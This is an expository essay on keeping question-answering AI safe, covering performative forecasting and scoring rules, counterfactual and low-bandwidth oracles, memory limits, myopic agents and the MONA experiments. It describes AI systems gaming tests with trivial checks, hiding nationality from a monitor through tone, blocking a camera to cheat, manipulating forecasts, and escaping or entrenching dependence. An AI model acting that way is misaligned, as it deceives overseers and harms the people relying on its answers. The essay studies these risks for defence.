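Byrnes's most practical suggestion was a rule that very capable general AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. An outside inspector would have some chance of verifying this, mostly by checking what the machine is connected to. Checking that an agent has only a "low impact" on the world would be far harder. He did not claim that his rule would be easy to enforce everywhere or would remove all the danger.

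One commenter objected that governments and companies would resist the rule by insisting that each upgrade was still narrow AI. Inspectors would need to tell when a system had become general enough for the rule to apply, and nobody has a clear test for that. The rule also doesn't stop someone from reading a bad plan off the screen and following it, which is why Byrnes needed the assumption about honest answers. Honesty might not be enough either, as the example of the farmer and the beetles shows. People could rely on an oracle's design for its successor only if they knew it had told them about the drawbacks they hadn't thought to ask about.

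Byrnes marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note saying that it contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The argument for a simple rule still seems better than he thought, at least for stopping planners from carrying out their own plans. The rule would not have saved the patient, because the patient only had to read the screen to be harmed.

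## The forecaster whose predictions change what happens

A forecaster only estimates probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain or a 60% chance of a bank failure, and its makers score it on what then happens. Unlike a planner, it doesn't recommend actions for its users to question, so it seems the answer-only system most likely to be harmless.

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, a start-up is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics, and it expects every household to use it. An intern points out that a machine with so many users will affect what it predicts. If it predicts that a share price will rise, people will buy the shares, pushing the price up. The intern is told that the machine has no goals and only tries to be accurate. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a prediction that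 comes true only because people believed it still counts as accurate.

A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such effects, gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers take that route that it jams. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls this a self-refuting prophecy.

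### Scoring a forecast

To train or reward a forecaster, its makers need to score each forecast against the outcome. A common method is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the forecast probability. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

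If the forecaster announces p and the real probability is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. The uncertainty is greatest when q is one half and disappears when q is 0 or 1. A forecaster that can't affect the weather can't change the uncertainty, so it does best by announcing what it believes, which makes the error zero. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened, is another. Developers use a version of it to train language models.

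Now suppose that people react to the forecast. Write f(p) for the probability that the event has once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct after everyone has heard it. The average penalty becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

and the forecaster can now reduce both terms. It can announce what it believes, or it can announce something that makes the outcome more certain.

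### A newspaper and a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper supposes that they react according to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces a 10% chance of a run, most depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it announces 90%, enough depositors panic that the chance really is 90%.

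Suppose the AI starts with a forecast of 50%, works out how readers would react, changes the forecast to match and repeats the process. Readers who saw 50% would produce a 47.6% chance of a run, so the AI lowers its forecast to 47.6%, then to 44.6%. After ten revisions the forecast is about 12% and still falling towards 10%. If the AI starts at 70%, the forecast reaches 88% after ten revisions and is still rising towards 90%. The forecast would stay at 60% only if it started at exactly 60%.

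The slope of f, meaning how many points the real probability moves when the forecast moves by one, determines whether a small discrepancy shrinks or grows with each revision. The slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point and 0.64 at the 90% one, so small discrepancies shrink there. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so they grow.

Extreme forecasts also score better. At a fixed point the forecast matches the true probability, so the expected penalty comes only from uncertainty about the outcome. That penalty is 0.24 at 60% but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others never scores best. Because 10% and 90% tie under the Brier score, an AI choosing among the honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer calm at the bank to a panic.

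If the AI is willing to be slightly dishonest, it can get an average penalty below 0.09. Under the same formula, announcing that a run is certain raises the real probability to 94.6%. The AI then gets a penalty of 1 in the other 5.4% of cases and no penalty otherwise, for an average of 0.054, which is lower than for any other forecast. An AI that cared only about its Brier score would therefore announce that a bank run was certain, and very probably cause one.

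### The intensive-care unit

Sometimes no forecast the AI could give would be accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. Among patients of a certain type, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. If the AI forecasts 90%, these patients get the extra care and only 20% die, but if it forecasts 20%, they don't get it and 90% die.

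| Forecast death rate | Extra care? | Actual death rate | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. That forecast misses the resulting death rate by 20 points, whereas any forecast above 70% misses by at least 50. Out of every 100 such patients, 70 die who would have lived with extra care, even though the scoring rule neither rewards nor penalizes deaths themselves.

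The obvious fix is to ask for two forecasts, one for patients who get extra care and one for patients who don't. The AI then no longer has to guess what the doctors will do, but it can still lower its penalty by giving a false forecast. If it honestly forecasts a 20% death rate with care and 90% without, the doctors provide the care and the AI's average penalty is 0.16. If it instead forecasts 95% with care and 90% without, care looks harmful and the doctors withhold it. The average penalty is then only 0.09, because outcomes are easier to predict without care. Nobody would discover that the 95% was false, since no patient would receive the care.

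This can happen whenever people use forecasts to choose between options. Hudson repeats a two-option example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. To make it concrete, suppose that a charity is choosing between two fundraising campaigns. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the charity uses the log score, under which higher is better. If the forecaster is honest, the charity runs the better campaign and the expected score is

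0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the forecaster says that the better campaign has only a 20% chance, the charity runs the other one. The forecaster told the truth about that one, so its expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie halves the charity's chance of success and improves the forecaster's score. Othman and Sandholm proved that if there is only one forecaster and the charity always picks whatever looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this. Hudson mentions two ways around the problem. The charity could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but a hospital could hardly assign extra care at random. Or the charity could reward the forecaster according to how much it likes the outcome, but then it would have to specify exactly what it wants.

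### How wrong the best-scoring forecast is

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem in these examples is general. If the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonable range of possibilities, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a forecast of a 30% chance of a strike would be exactly right, and each point added to or taken off the forecast moves the real chance by a tenth of a point in the same direction. Lowering the forecast to 29% adds about 0.0001 to the penalty for error but takes about 0.0004 off the penalty for uncertainty. Near a fixed point, a small lie adds very little to the penalty for error, because the error is squared, while the gain from making the event more certain is proportional to the size of the lie. The best-scoring forecast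 is 27.5%, which makes the real chance 29.75%.

The total gain in this case is about 0.0005, which a real system might never detect. The error grows with the forecaster's influence. For events with two outcomes and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed half the slope. If the slope is 0.5, meaning the real probability moves half a point for every point in the forecast, the forecast could be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. They found errors that large in simulations.

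They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions. Across 948 runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.100. A forecast would be that far off if two of its five probabilities were each wrong by about seven percentage points and the rest were correct. The simulated reactions were simple and linear, so this is only a rough guide to the error with real readers.

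If a question has two possible outcomes and the designers know a limit on the slope, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as they like. But the rule has to penalize some errors far more than others. If the slope can be as high as 1 and the designers want to keep predictions within 0.01 of the truth, the rule has to penalize a small error near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. Training with such a rule might produce an AI that is excellent at predicting events with a 67% chance and poor at predicting events with a 50% chance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designers know only the limit on the slope. Even a rule that made the newspaper's AI almost perfectly honest would still let it choose between predicting 10% and 90%.

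### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and score each on how much it beats the others. If one makes the outcome easier to predict, its rivals benefit just as much, so it gains nothing.

Suppose the charity asks two forecasters and goes by the more optimistic figure for each campaign. If both are honest, neither beats the other. If one says that the better campaign has a 20% chance, the charity still runs it because the other says 50%, and the liar scores −0.916 against the honest forecaster's −0.693. If the liar instead claims that the worse campaign has a 90% chance, the charity runs that one and the liar loses by more. If both tell the same lie, either could win by switching to the truth.

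Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities, the decision-maker in this arrangement always chooses the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. He also proves that no essentially different scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this. He concludes that this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

The options have to be specific enough that a forecast can't change how someone carries them out. Hudson imagines a diner who asks about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecast that the diner will dislike the meal can still influence what they order. More detailed options would help, and a search that halves the list with each comparison could handle a thousand options in about ten comparisons. The proof also covers only forecasters who care about nothing but their scores, which is a more serious limitation. If both forecasters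 wanted the charity to depend on them more, they could tell the same lie and neither would lose to the other.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. He deliberately trained the networks to take account of how their forecasts would affect a simulated user's choice. Without competition, they became better at forecasting the outcome of whichever action the user took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising.

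In another experiment, competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The most effective version scored two slightly different forecasts from the same network against each other, and it worked better than simply removing the incentive to manipulate. The experiments are good evidence that competition can help when the incentive is present, but they don't show how often the incentive would arise, because Hudson built it into them.

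### Reporting several answers at once

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, June 2026) proposes a different approach, which leaves the forecaster's influence alone and removes its choice between fixed points. Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer, which some researchers have suggested asking for instead, describes a world that the person asking isn't in.

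Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The fixed points are 10%, 80% and 90%. The slopes there are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 80% is a tipping point, like 60% in the bank example. An oracle that picks one of the three is making a decision about the founder's life, and her question gave it no basis for that decision.

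He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. The founder may take the whole set seriously or only part of it, and the real chance of success would depend on which. The set must contain every chance that could result and no others, and if several sets meet this condition, the oracle must report the smallest.

The set can be built starting from empty. If the oracle declines to answer, the start-up has a 40% chance, so 40% goes into the set. If the oracle answered 40%, investors would be a little discouraged and the chance would fall to 31%, so 31% goes in too. A founder who heard both numbers would have a 27% chance, which is also added. Once no new values appear, the set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It never reaches 80% or 90%, because 40% is below the tipping point.

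Heitzig also offers a version that starts with all three fixed points in the set, which gives the whole range from 10% to 90% as the answer. This answer doesn't favor any of the three, but the founder learns almost nothing from it. The narrower answer is more useful, but it leaves out the futures in which the company thrives. People have to decide in advance which version to use, and that decision could matter as much to the founder as the choice they took away from the oracle.

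The rule also depends on predicting how people would react to answers they never receive. Only the answer the oracle gives is tested against events, which Heitzig lists as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between fixed points to auditable rules outside the predictor, and Heitzig offers his rule as a candidate.

### Would training reward influence?

So far we have assumed that the forecaster chooses its answers to get a good score, but ordinary training doesn't obviously produce such a forecaster. When developers train a model on past events, they repeatedly make small adjustments so that it gives more probability to what happened. The model's predictions during training can't change whether a bank failed in 2008, so training doesn't reward an ability to cause bank runs.

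An appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* considers what happens if developers publish the forecasts and keep training on the results. If each update treats the latest outcomes as given and only moves the forecast towards them, the forecasts settle at a fixed point under suitable conditions. Where they started determines which fixed point they reach, since the training doesn't select for the most predictable outcome. The newspaper's AI could still end up at 90% and cause a bank run, but only through bad luck in where its forecasts started. The intensive-care example has no fixed point, and Hudson notes that the forecast there would keep moving back and forth across the 70% threshold.

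How the updates work matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, whatever the reason for the high score. If developers used it on live forecasts that people acted on, it would tend to find the 70% forecast in the intensive-care unit. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes developers already using the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning, with improvements of 5–10%. Forecasts still can't affect the answers if the questions come from the past, but that protection is lost if the rewards come from new questions whose answers the forecasts can affect.

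Hudson lists four ways the incentive could arise without anyone intending it. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, because someone designed it to or because it learned to during training. Developers or markets might select models by their results. A model trained only on past events might apply what it learned to situations where it can affect the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment.

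*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that a model could make self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing that it is the forecaster, as long as it believes in very good predictors. Suppose a model has learned that a newspaper's forecasts come true, and it expects the newspaper to announce 90%. It will then forecast 90% itself, even if it doesn't recognise that it is the newspaper's forecaster.

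Selection among models has the best experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple learners predict two random numbers. Both numbers were zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if a learner predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would be exactly zero in the next round and so easy to predict. Learners with ordinary gradient training ignored this opportunity, as their designers intended.

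The researchers then kept the scoring rule the same but added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners now often made the bad prediction because training had favoured it for its later benefits. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common.

Another test used a game in which a learner lost half a point immediately by cooperating but gained a full point in the next round. The designers wanted learners that optimized only for the current round and so never cooperated. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. So did Q-learning, a standard method that involves no selection between learners. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its recent choices were correlated with its current one, so cooperating appeared to bring an immediate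 reward. Giving a system an objective that ignores future rewards may therefore not be enough to prevent behavior that increases them.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service in which reading about a topic made users more interested in it and poor recommendations drove users away. Adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinarily trained ones only when their accuracy was above 60%, and less accurate ones caused less. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

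### Language models and the step to takeover

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly test whether a language model distorts its forecasts to influence what happens. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) lists forecasts that affect their own outcomes among the risks of using these models, but that is not evidence that a model has learned to exploit this effect.

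The closest evidence is about whether people copy AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the models' forecasting biases with those of people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release, probably because the models had learned from the same news and writing as the people. After the release it was −0.28. If people were simply following the models, we would expect it to have stayed high. The forecasters may have noticed the models' biases and corrected for them. But people who enter forecasting contests are probably more careful than most, so this is weak evidence of how staff in a hospital or a ministry would respond to a model's forecasts.

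Even a forecaster that fully exploited its influence would be seeking certainty, which would only sometimes bring it power. Suppose a government asks its forecasting system how likely ministries are to still depend on it in ten years. If the system forecasts 98%, the ministries stop training their own analysts, and the probability becomes 98%. If it forecasts 5%, they keep training them, and the probability becomes 5%. The average penalty is about 0.02 for the 98% forecast and 0.05 for the 5% forecast, so the system chooses 98% and becomes much harder to remove. But if the lower self-fulfilling forecast had been 1%, its penalty would have been about 0.01, and the same system would have helped the government stay independent.

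For this to lead to a takeover, the more predictable futures would have to be fairly consistently the ones in which people have less control. That is possible. A ministry that follows a program's instructions is probably easier to predict than one full of people arguing, and Hudson notes that a dead person is more predictable than a live one. A single forecast would rarely have enough effect, so the system would also need to answer many important questions for people who took its answers seriously.

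People might not notice the problem from the system's record. The intensive-care forecaster would be easy to catch, because 90% of the patients die when it predicts 70%. But a forecaster that chose between fixed points would have an excellent record. If it gave a 98% chance on many such questions, about 98% of those events would happen, and the government would have good reason to trust it more.

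## Limits on what an oracle can send, remember and aim for

A forecaster can raise its score by influencing events only if somebody reads the forecast before it is scored. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two oracle designs, which they revised the next year. The *counterfactual oracle* uses this fact and is scored only when nobody reads its answer. The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a short list of answers.

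Both designs pessimistically assume that at least one message the oracle could print would get its operators to release it, and that the oracle may be clever enough to find that message. Once free, it could give itself the highest possible score from then on, so an oracle that cares about its score would rather escape than answer honestly. The counterfactual design ensures that the oracle gains nothing by sending the dangerous message, and the low-bandwidth design excludes that message from the list of answers the oracle can choose from.

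### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Suppose a newspaper asks a counterfactual oracle how likely a bank run is. The oracle writes its forecast, and a random device then decides whether anyone will see it. In 99 cases out of 100 the newspaper prints the forecast, and the oracle scores zero whatever happens to the bank. In the remaining case, which Armstrong calls an *erasure*, a machine locks the forecast away, waits for the outcome and scores it. The rule is

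reward = E × S,

where E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for accuracy.

A message that would persuade the operators to release the oracle now earns nothing, because E is zero whenever they read it and an unread message can't persuade them. The same goes for a forecast that causes a panic, like the best-scoring one in the previous section's bank example. If the chance of a run is 20% when no forecast appears, a counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 20%. Readers will still react to that forecast, and by the formula in that example their reaction lowers the chance to about 16%. The forecast is then about four points too high, but the oracle didn't choose it for its effect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram of causes and effects in which nothing that happens in the actual world affects the oracle's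 reward.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the counterfactual oracle in a simulation where it predicted the profits of 26 companies and each published prediction changed the profits. The prediction error went to zero when the answers stayed hidden, but not when people read them. To see why, suppose a company would earn 10 million if nobody saw a forecast, and each million in a published forecast adds 0.2 million to its profits by attracting customers. A perfectly trained counterfactual oracle predicts 10 million, and the company earns 12 million once the forecast is published. A forecast of 12.5 million would have come true, but to find it the oracle would have to account for its own influence, which its design gives it no reason to do.

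*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the answer will prove false. If the oracle says that the river will flood the market square, and the town builds a wall in time to prevent it, the forecast was useful even though it turned out to be wrong. The design is less useful to someone like Heitzig's founder, who wants to know what will happen after her investors have read the answer.

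Erasing answers is also wasteful. If one answer in 100 is erased, a thousand questions produce only ten scored answers, and the ten people who asked those questions get no reply. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. The oracle works out what would follow if nobody read its answer, and the answer is always shown. Everyone then gets a reply, but presumably there are no real erasures to check the planning model against.

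Using several oracles causes a more serious problem. Suppose two newspapers each own a counterfactual oracle with its own random device. When the first newspaper's forecast stays hidden, the public can still read the second's forecast 99% of the time. Each oracle therefore learns from a world that the other has influenced. Together they could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, even though neither could gain from its own influence. The newspapers could fix this by sharing one random device and hiding both forecasts at once, but they would have to agree to do so.

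Another objection is that a future agent could adopt a policy of making the oracle's hidden predictions come true, provided that its printed predictions lead people to build that agent. The oracle can't tell in advance which of its answers people will read, so it might give answers that suit the agent. This seems far-fetched for current systems, since the oracle would have to rely on the behaviour of a machine nobody has built. But a superintelligent oracle might be able to reason this way, and Armstrong and O'Rorke meant their designs to work for such oracles too.

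### A short list of allowed answers

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list of possible answers, check that none of them could get the oracle released, and then let it pick one. People can read every answer it gives, but the design relies on that earlier check. The operators settle the oracle's reward for each question before asking the next, so it gains nothing from using an answer to influence later questions.

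The questions must also have a best answer that stays best after the oracle announces it. "Which of these 32 compounds binds most strongly to this protein?" is a good question because chemists can test the answer and announcing it doesn't change the chemistry. By contrast, "Which of these 32 shares will rise most this week?" would let the oracle choose among several answers, because announcing any one of them could make it come true.

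*Bandwidth* is the amount of information, in bits, that a system can send out in its answers. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among 32 answers carries five. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers that somebody has to check. At ten seconds per answer, a person could check 32 answers in about five minutes and 1,024 answers, or ten bits, in just under three hours. Twenty bits allows about a million answers, which would take about four months of continuous work to check.

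A chatbot's reply can carry far more information than this. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a reply of 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits. The number of possible replies of that length is a 1 followed by 2,500 zeros. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check in advance.

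Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't limit how much people will do in response. If a company asks whether a new agent is safe to release, the wrong answer takes only one bit. The operators could put "yes" on the list only if they already knew that acting on it would be safe, and then they would have little need to ask. Low bandwidth is therefore better suited to questions where a wrong answer wastes an afternoon of laboratory work than to those where it leads to disaster.

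### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Operators who trust only five-bit answers might have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against this unless the operators can check the first half before they run the second oracle. If the operators can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that nobody would have allowed on a list.

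Checking two oracles' answers separately doesn't show whether the answers are safe in combination. For example, suppose each oracle picks from an approved list of cleaning products, each safe to use on a bathroom floor. If one oracle recommends bleach and the other recommends ammonia, a person who follows both recommendations could fill the bathroom with poisonous gas. With 32 answers on each list, the operators approved 64 answers but exposed themselves to 1,024 possible pairs.

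Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend questions that break into small parts, each of which the operators can verify. The operators would use a separate oracle for each part, checking its answer, rewarding it and shutting it down before starting the next. This works for a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit, but not for one that gives no feedback until all the digits are right.

A single oracle that answers many questions raises the same difficulty. Each yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but twenty of them can pick out one plan from about a million. The limit on bandwidth therefore has to be combined with limits on what the oracle remembers and what it aims for.

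### What an oracle without memory can't do

*Statelessness* means keeping no memory from one question to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model as a mathematical function that takes a prompt and returns an answer. Answering doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so the new prompt must include anything the model needs from the last exchange. A model stores temporary information while it writes an answer, but *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the system typically discards this information when the answer ends.

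A chat model that sees only the public conversation can't properly host a game of hangman, because it has nowhere to store the secret word while the other player guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proves that such a model can't stay consistent with one fixed word while the conversation still leaves more than one possible. Standard models failed at tasks of this kind, either losing track of the secret or revealing it.

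Maintaining a secret plan is harder for an oracle than keeping a single word secret. The oracle that gradually made an agriculture ministry depend on it needed about ten years of answers that all served the same goal. A stateless oracle would start each session with no record of that goal.

An oracle might not need a record, though, if it would choose the same direction every time. Suppose a million managers separately ask a model whether to hire someone or buy software, and half would choose software without its advice. If the model's answers raise this share to 55%, another 50,000 managers buy software. The copies answering them don't need to communicate or have any information about each other. Copies that do have this information could coordinate more closely, because each could predict the others' answers by considering what it would say in their place. Two identical five-bit oracles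 might divide up a dangerous message this way without communicating.

Records of an oracle's past sessions can also be stored outside it. A ministry files its oracle's past advice, companies keep logs, and people post chatbot answers on the web, where a later copy of the model may find them. Users can also copy text from one session into the next. Even an oracle with no memory between sessions can cause harm with a single answer, such as a dangerous DNA sequence.

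Developers work hard to add memory because it is useful. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to take notes, index documents and delete parts of their own working text that they no longer needed. On a test of memory for past chats, these models were 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than standard ones. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* recommends a private working memory, which could let a model play hangman properly but would also give it somewhere to keep a plan that its users can't see.

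### An oracle that ignores tomorrow

A *myopic* oracle aims only for a good score on its present answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes it as choosing each prediction only for how that prediction turns out, while a non-myopic oracle also considers its other predictions. An oracle can be myopic even if it remembers past questions, and lacking memory does not make it myopic.

A myopic oracle would have no reason to try to get easier questions in the future, or to make people depend on it if that would benefit it only later. It could still give a terrible answer that scored well immediately, or flatter the person who awards the score.

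*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a myopic agent with an unusual box. The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, with a human operator inside. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

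The agriculture ministry's officials could leave with an answer before the oracle had received its reward for it. In Cohen's room, by contrast, every reward is final before the operator can affect anything outside. Taking over the world would therefore earn the agent no extra reward, even if it knew exactly how to do it.

However, the agent has to learn this. It might instead suspect that its real reward is whatever number ends up stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would change the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. The counterfactual oracle has a similar weakness if it can imagine somebody altering the record of whether an erasure took place.

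Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks the outside world throughout. If each extra memory cell halves a model's starting weight, ten extra cells reduce it to about a thousandth. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will very probably eventually use only harmless models and continue to do so.

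The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models need more memory. It also applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect safety before then. They think the agent would learn quite early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternative worlds. The proof is still useful because it shows that, under these assumptions, a very capable system need not seek power.

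The agent also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't count this as a dangerous failure, since the operators can find a mistake, learn from it and ask in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal. That seems right for a disputed proof, but if the question was whether to release another AI, the operators might not get another episode in which to correct a mistake.

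### Training that rewards one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied myopia to language models that developers can actually train. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a remedy for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers would not have wanted.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the total reward from that step to the end of the task. A model can therefore learn to take an odd early step because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA adjusts each step only for the reward on that step. To keep the model useful on long tasks, an overseer adds a reward for how helpful the step looks for the future, which the overseer must judge without waiting to see the outcome.

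In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It got credit for correct tests and then for a program that passed them. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, it had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model that Farquhar and colleagues trained with MONA sorted the list. It scored lower on the training measure but higher on tests that the researchers had kept back.

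Another experiment bears more directly on what a model can hide in text. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan after seeing only its own rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model gained a point for each right answer and lost a point for each wrong one, so it could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 using only the finances. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

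Ordinary training produced a model that scored above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It described English applicants in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change made no difference. So training can teach a model to pass information to itself through text that looks harmless to a monitor, and a stateless model could presumably do the same through any text it will see again.

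The last experiment used a small grid in which a simple program pushes boxes into a hole. It should push in only one, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The program can earn more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original experiment, ordinary training produced this trick 91.5% of the time. Training with MONA never produced it, and the program did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

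These results depend on a good overseer. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried judging each rewrite by the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The rewriting model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because approval now depended on the outcome. In the grid, letting the program look further ahead generally improved its performance but made it more likely to block the camera.

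Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid with one that had learned from examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. A program that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat, so this result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

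MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers should keep each step small enough to judge accurately, which could become very restrictive for a superhuman system. An overseer also won't approve a step without seeing why it is good, so Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably have missed AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled experts in a 2016 Go match but turned out to be brilliant.

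### What current chatbots have given up

Chatbots in 2025 and 2026 have few of these limits. They write long answers, many save notes about their users, and developers increasingly train the underlying models on tasks with many steps.

| Limit | Where it survives | What people gain by lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unread answers | The first stage of training, on text written before the model existed | Feedback from real users |
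| A short list of answers | Narrow tools such as spam filters | Explanations, essays and working code |
| No memory between questions | The model itself, but often not the product around it | An assistant that remembers earlier conversations |
| Rewarding one step at a time | Training on ratings of single replies | Strategies that take many steps to pay off |

Customers pay for most of the gains in the last column. A spam filter that answers yes or no is about as safe as an oracle can be, but it can't plan a holiday. Genewein and colleagues accept that myopic AI could avoid some of the drive to acquire resources and preserve itself, but the cost of human checks still pushes developers towards more autonomous systems.

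Developers could restore some of the limits for particular jobs. A bank could let a model only approve or refuse payments, and could clear its memory after each decision. The model could still wrongly refuse payments, but it would struggle to carry out a plan.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the possible harm is still limited and may not justify the loss in performance. They would first watch more closely for reward hacking. But they warn developers against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training over many steps, unless the developers can tolerate a model that learns to hide its reasoning, as the loan model did.

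## A predictor that contains a goal-directed process

Rewarding an oracle only for its present answer, or only for answers that nobody reads, works only if the oracle aims for that reward. Training doesn't guarantee that it will. Developers keep models that score well, usually without knowing how they do it, and a model could score well because good scores help it achieve some other goal.

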